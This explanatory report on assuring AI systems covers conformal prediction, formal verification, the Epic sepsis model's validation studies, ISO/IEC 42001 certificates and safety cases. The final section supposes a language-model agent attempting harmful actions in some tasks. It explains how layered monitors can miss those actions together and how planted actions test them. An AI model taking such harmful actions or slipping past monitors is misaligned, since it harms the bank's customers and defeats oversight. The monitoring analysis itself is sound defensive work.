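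Standard test sets can also miss failures that matter to users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The resulting models made errors such as giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, but scored about the same on benchmarks.

### Conformal prediction

A diagnostic model may give pneumonia a probability of 70%, but that figure can be badly off. Conformal prediction is a method that turns such probabilities into a list of possible answers, and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. A hospital that wants a rate of 95% would proceed like this:

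1. It collects 999 patients with confirmed diagnoses whose data played no part in training the model.
2. For each patient, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as its threshold. (With n patients, the position is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.)
4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score would not exceed the threshold.

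If the threshold is 0.88, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%. For a patient whose probabilities are 70% for pneumonia, 22% for heart failure and 8% for chronic lung disease, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. So there is at least a 95% chance that it is among the lowest 950, which puts the true diagnosis on her list. This proof holds for any model, however bad. But a bad model will list all three diagnoses for most patients, which includes the true one but doesn't help identify it.

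The 95% is an average over patients and over the samples the hospital might have collected. With one sample of 999 patients, the actual rate will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.3%. With 99 patients, it could easily be 90% or 98%.

An average can also hide a group for whom the method works poorly. If a tenth of the patients have a rate of only 80%, the overall rate is still 95% as long as the other patients have about 96.7%:

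0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 96.7% ≈ 95%

Among 10,000 patients, the lists would miss the true diagnosis for 200 of the 1,000 people in the group and 300 of the other 9,000. The group would make up 10% of the patients but 40% of the misses. Finding this disparity requires counting the misses by group, because the explanations of individual diagnoses could all be accurate and still not reveal it.

If the hospital knows which group matters, it can calculate a separate threshold for that group. It needs at least 19 confirmed patients from the group to do so, and preferably hundreds. It can't do this for every combination of age, illness and scanner, because most combinations would have too few patients.

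Doctors could also misread the guarantee. The 95% applies to all patients together, not separately to those whose list contains a single diagnosis, which is when doctors may feel safest. If 6,000 of the 10,000 patients get a list of one, and all 500 misses are among them, the single diagnosis is correct for less than 92% of these patients.

The bank cannot calculate such scores for refused applicants, whose outcomes it never sees, so conformal prediction is of little use for them.

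### Formal verification

Formal verification proves that a system has a precisely stated property for every input in a given range. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University used a program called Reluplex to check experimental neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. One property they checked was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast.

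Reluplex searched for a counterexample, an input within that range for which the network gives this advice. Each of the network's 300 units either passes a number on or outputs zero. Once the program has fixed which units do which, the network becomes a set of linear equations that it can solve exactly. The 2^300 combinations are far too many to try one by one, but the program can rule out huge numbers of them at once. Reluplex proved that no counterexample exists for any of the 42 networks that the researchers checked against this property. For a different property, it found a situation in which one network gave the wrong advice.

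No number of tests could have established the first result, because distances and angles vary continuously. An attribution would hardly have helped with the second, because it explains the network's advice in one encounter, and someone would already have had to pick the faulty one.

However, a proof covers only what people have specified. This one doesn't apply to an aircraft 1,900 feet away, and it assumes that the sensors report the right distance. It also covers only one piece of advice, "clear of conflict". A network that always steered towards the other aircraft would have the same property, because it would never give that advice.

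The bank could prove that higher income never counts against an applicant, but that would also be true of a model that gives everyone a risk of 14%. Hospitals have a harder problem because nobody can write a formula about pixels that defines what a tumour looks like. A hospital could instead verify that making a particular scan up to 1% brighter never changes the result, but a network that misses the tumour at every brightness would also pass this check.

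Bengio and colleagues see verification tools as a way to make more confident claims about safety. But they note that current methods depend on assumptions and that the resulting systems rarely perform as well as others in practice.

### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

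In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, in which its AUC was only 0.63. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. Doctors had also often started treatment without the model's help. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

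Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The model's performance also differs between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for this first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The meta-analysis put the average at 0.65 and attributed almost all the variation to real differences between sites rather than chance.

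Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses boosted trees like the bank's and adapts to each hospital's past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use at four US health systems, with 227,091 hospital visits. It did better than the first version at every site. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

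| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no reliable score in time | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have missed many more with Emory's threshold of 37. The last row makes the results less impressive. The model needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who already had sepsis before one was available. At Michigan, that left 69.9% of sepsis cases, and 60% of those is only about 42% of all cases.

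The test may also have overstated the model's performance. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. They found no increase in the sepsis rate after the switch to the new version, so this effect was probably small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided it by hiding the scores from doctors while the second version ran during 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. These figures include many easy cases, because 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC was 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. It was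 also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before doctors first ordered lactic acid, a blood test for suspected sepsis. The model is therefore less useful before doctors have noticed anything.

Neither study measured whether alerts save lives. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis alert, combined with a message to a pharmacist, cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. This is direct evidence of faster treatment, though some of the gain may be due to the pharmacist.

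An explanation could have exposed one fault in the first version of Epic's model. It was a logistic regression, so anyone with access to its weights could have read them. A doctor who saw antibiotics among the inputs would have realised at once that the predictions depended partly on whether doctors already suspected an infection. But nobody could have told from the weights that the model would miss 67% of the cases at Michigan, or that its accuracy would vary so much between hospitals. The second version is harder to interpret but more accurate. Even so, Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

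### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Hospitals and banks may prefer to buy from a supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must assess its AI risks and the possible effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Auditors from an independent certification body then read documents, interview staff and examine a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

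The standard sets no minimum AUC and no maximum failure rate. The auditors may ask the software firm for its validation report, but they don't repeat the validation. The firm could therefore hold a valid certificate and still sell a model that underestimates the risk of default. A hospital could not have learned from such a certificate that an alert would miss two thirds of sepsis cases. Auditors may also confirm that a firm has a procedure for explaining outputs, but this doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

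The certificate is evidence that a process was in place. This has some value, because a firm that records faults and has someone responsible for fixing them is easier to work with when something goes wrong. But the firm chooses which of its activities to include, so the buyer should read the scope printed on the certificate. It may cover the firm's customer-service chatbot but not its credit model. The firm also has to keep a list of the standard's controls, with its reasons for leaving any out, which the buyer can ask to see.

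### A safety case for the loan model

A safety case uses all this material as evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure as a claim that is either true or false, evidence consisting of facts such as test results, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

The bank's main claim might be that for the next 12 months, it can use version 3 of the model for personal loans of up to €30,000 without an unacceptable risk of wrongful refusals. It could split this into five smaller claims:

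| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Can an explanation serve as evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few files contain errors | No mistakes in 1,000 random applications | The sample is older than the deal with the comparison website | No, because the model uses the figures in the file whether or not they are true |
| Risk estimates are accurate near the cut-off | Of 2,000 later loans with an average estimate of 9%, 176 ended in default | The bank has no results for people it refused | No, because a wrong estimate can have a faithful explanation |
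| A higher income never counts against anyone | A proof from the way the firm built the trees | The running software may differ from the design | Yes, if it is a readable model's own income curve, but not if it is a SHAP value |
| Rounded job dates don't affect decisions | Correcting the dates in 5,000 applications changed no decision | There may be other quirks that nobody has looked for | As a lead, if it first drew attention to the dates |
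| Loan officers correct wrong scores | They caught 60 of 100 planted errors | Real errors may be harder to spot | No, but a trial can show whether it helps officers |

To turn the table into a safety case, the bank has to argue from these claims to the main one. It might argue that up to about 150 files a year contain an error and that loan officers catch at least half of all errors, allowing for chance in the trial, so at most about 75 people a year get a decision based on a wrong file.

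Writing the argument out like this reveals a gap. The bank planted wrong scores in its trial, and an officer may notice those because they don't fit the file. When a late payment is misfiled, the score does fit the file, so the officer has nothing to notice. The bank therefore has no evidence that officers catch half of these errors, and it has to go back to 150 until it runs another trial with misfiled payments.

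Somebody must also decide whether 75 or 150 is acceptable. The bank could argue that the model does no worse than loan officers did without it. Lee and colleagues observe that AI safety arguments often rest on such comparisons, and that the people or systems used for comparison were never formally certified. If the officers wrongly refused 400 people a year, a model that was only slightly better would still wrongly refuse almost as many.

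The safety case also needs a rule for when it expires. Lee and colleagues want safety cases for AI to change with the system, because an update can invalidate old evidence. The bank could reopen the case whenever its protocol requires a new review of the model. The comparison website is already a reason to reopen it, and the first claim needs a fresh sample before anyone relies on it.

### Does the person who approves the system understand the case?

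Writing a safety case used to require people who understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is changing, because organisations are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can write documents that look coherent. The bank's head of lending might approve a polished safety case that nobody at the bank could defend. Barrett and colleagues propose two additional documents to prevent this.

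The first, the Understanding Basis, sets out why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the argument holds together, rests on evidence and agrees with outside sources. It also covers which simplifications the case makes and whether each is "true enough". Explanations of a model can be assessed in the same way. For example, "Late payments matter most to the model", a summary of thousands of SHAP values, may be true enough for deciding which data feed to check first, but not for promising an applicant that she will get the loan once her late payments are gone.

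The second is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand the case well enough and supports that claim. She should be able to explain the case in her own words, challenge it, and predict what would happen if one piece of evidence turned out to be weak. Barrett and colleagues suggest tests such as defending the case without AI help or finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

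In the statement, the head of lending lists what she does not understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. She may not know how Tree SHAP calculates its values, but if none of the claims relies on those values, she only has to record the gap. She also doesn't know whether the people just above the cut-off would have repaid, and a claim about wrongful refusals depends heavily on that. Under the method, she has to resolve this gap, give good reasons for trusting someone else's understanding of it, or not approve the model. One way to resolve it would be to lend to a small random sample of these people.

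There is little evidence so far that this works. Barrett and colleagues tried the method by playing through the decisions of a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots, and found that it prompted improvements to the system and its safety case. But they have not yet given the tests to decision-makers, so nobody knows whether people who pass them make better decisions.

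### Claims about general-purpose AI

A safety case for the bank's document-collecting agent would be much harder to write, because the agent runs on a general-purpose language model. Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that such systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but the safety policies that leading AI companies publish typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk. Barrett and colleagues note that these companies also don't supply customers with safety cases for the models, so customers have none to build into their own safety cases.

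The bank could use several safeguards on the agent, which Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. How much protection this adds depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same actions. Suppose the agent attempts a harmful action in 1% of tasks and each of two monitors misses 10% of these attempts. If the monitors' misses are independent, a harmful action gets past both in 1 task in 10,000. If both monitors run on the same language model and miss the same attempts, the figure is 1 in 1,000. The bank can estimate how often both monitors miss the same action by planting harmful actions and counting how many get past both, but the result will apply only to actions like those it planted.

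The claim about deleted records can be firmer, because a technician can check the permissions of the agent's database account directly. That claim doesn't depend on how the language model behaves or which version the supplier is running.
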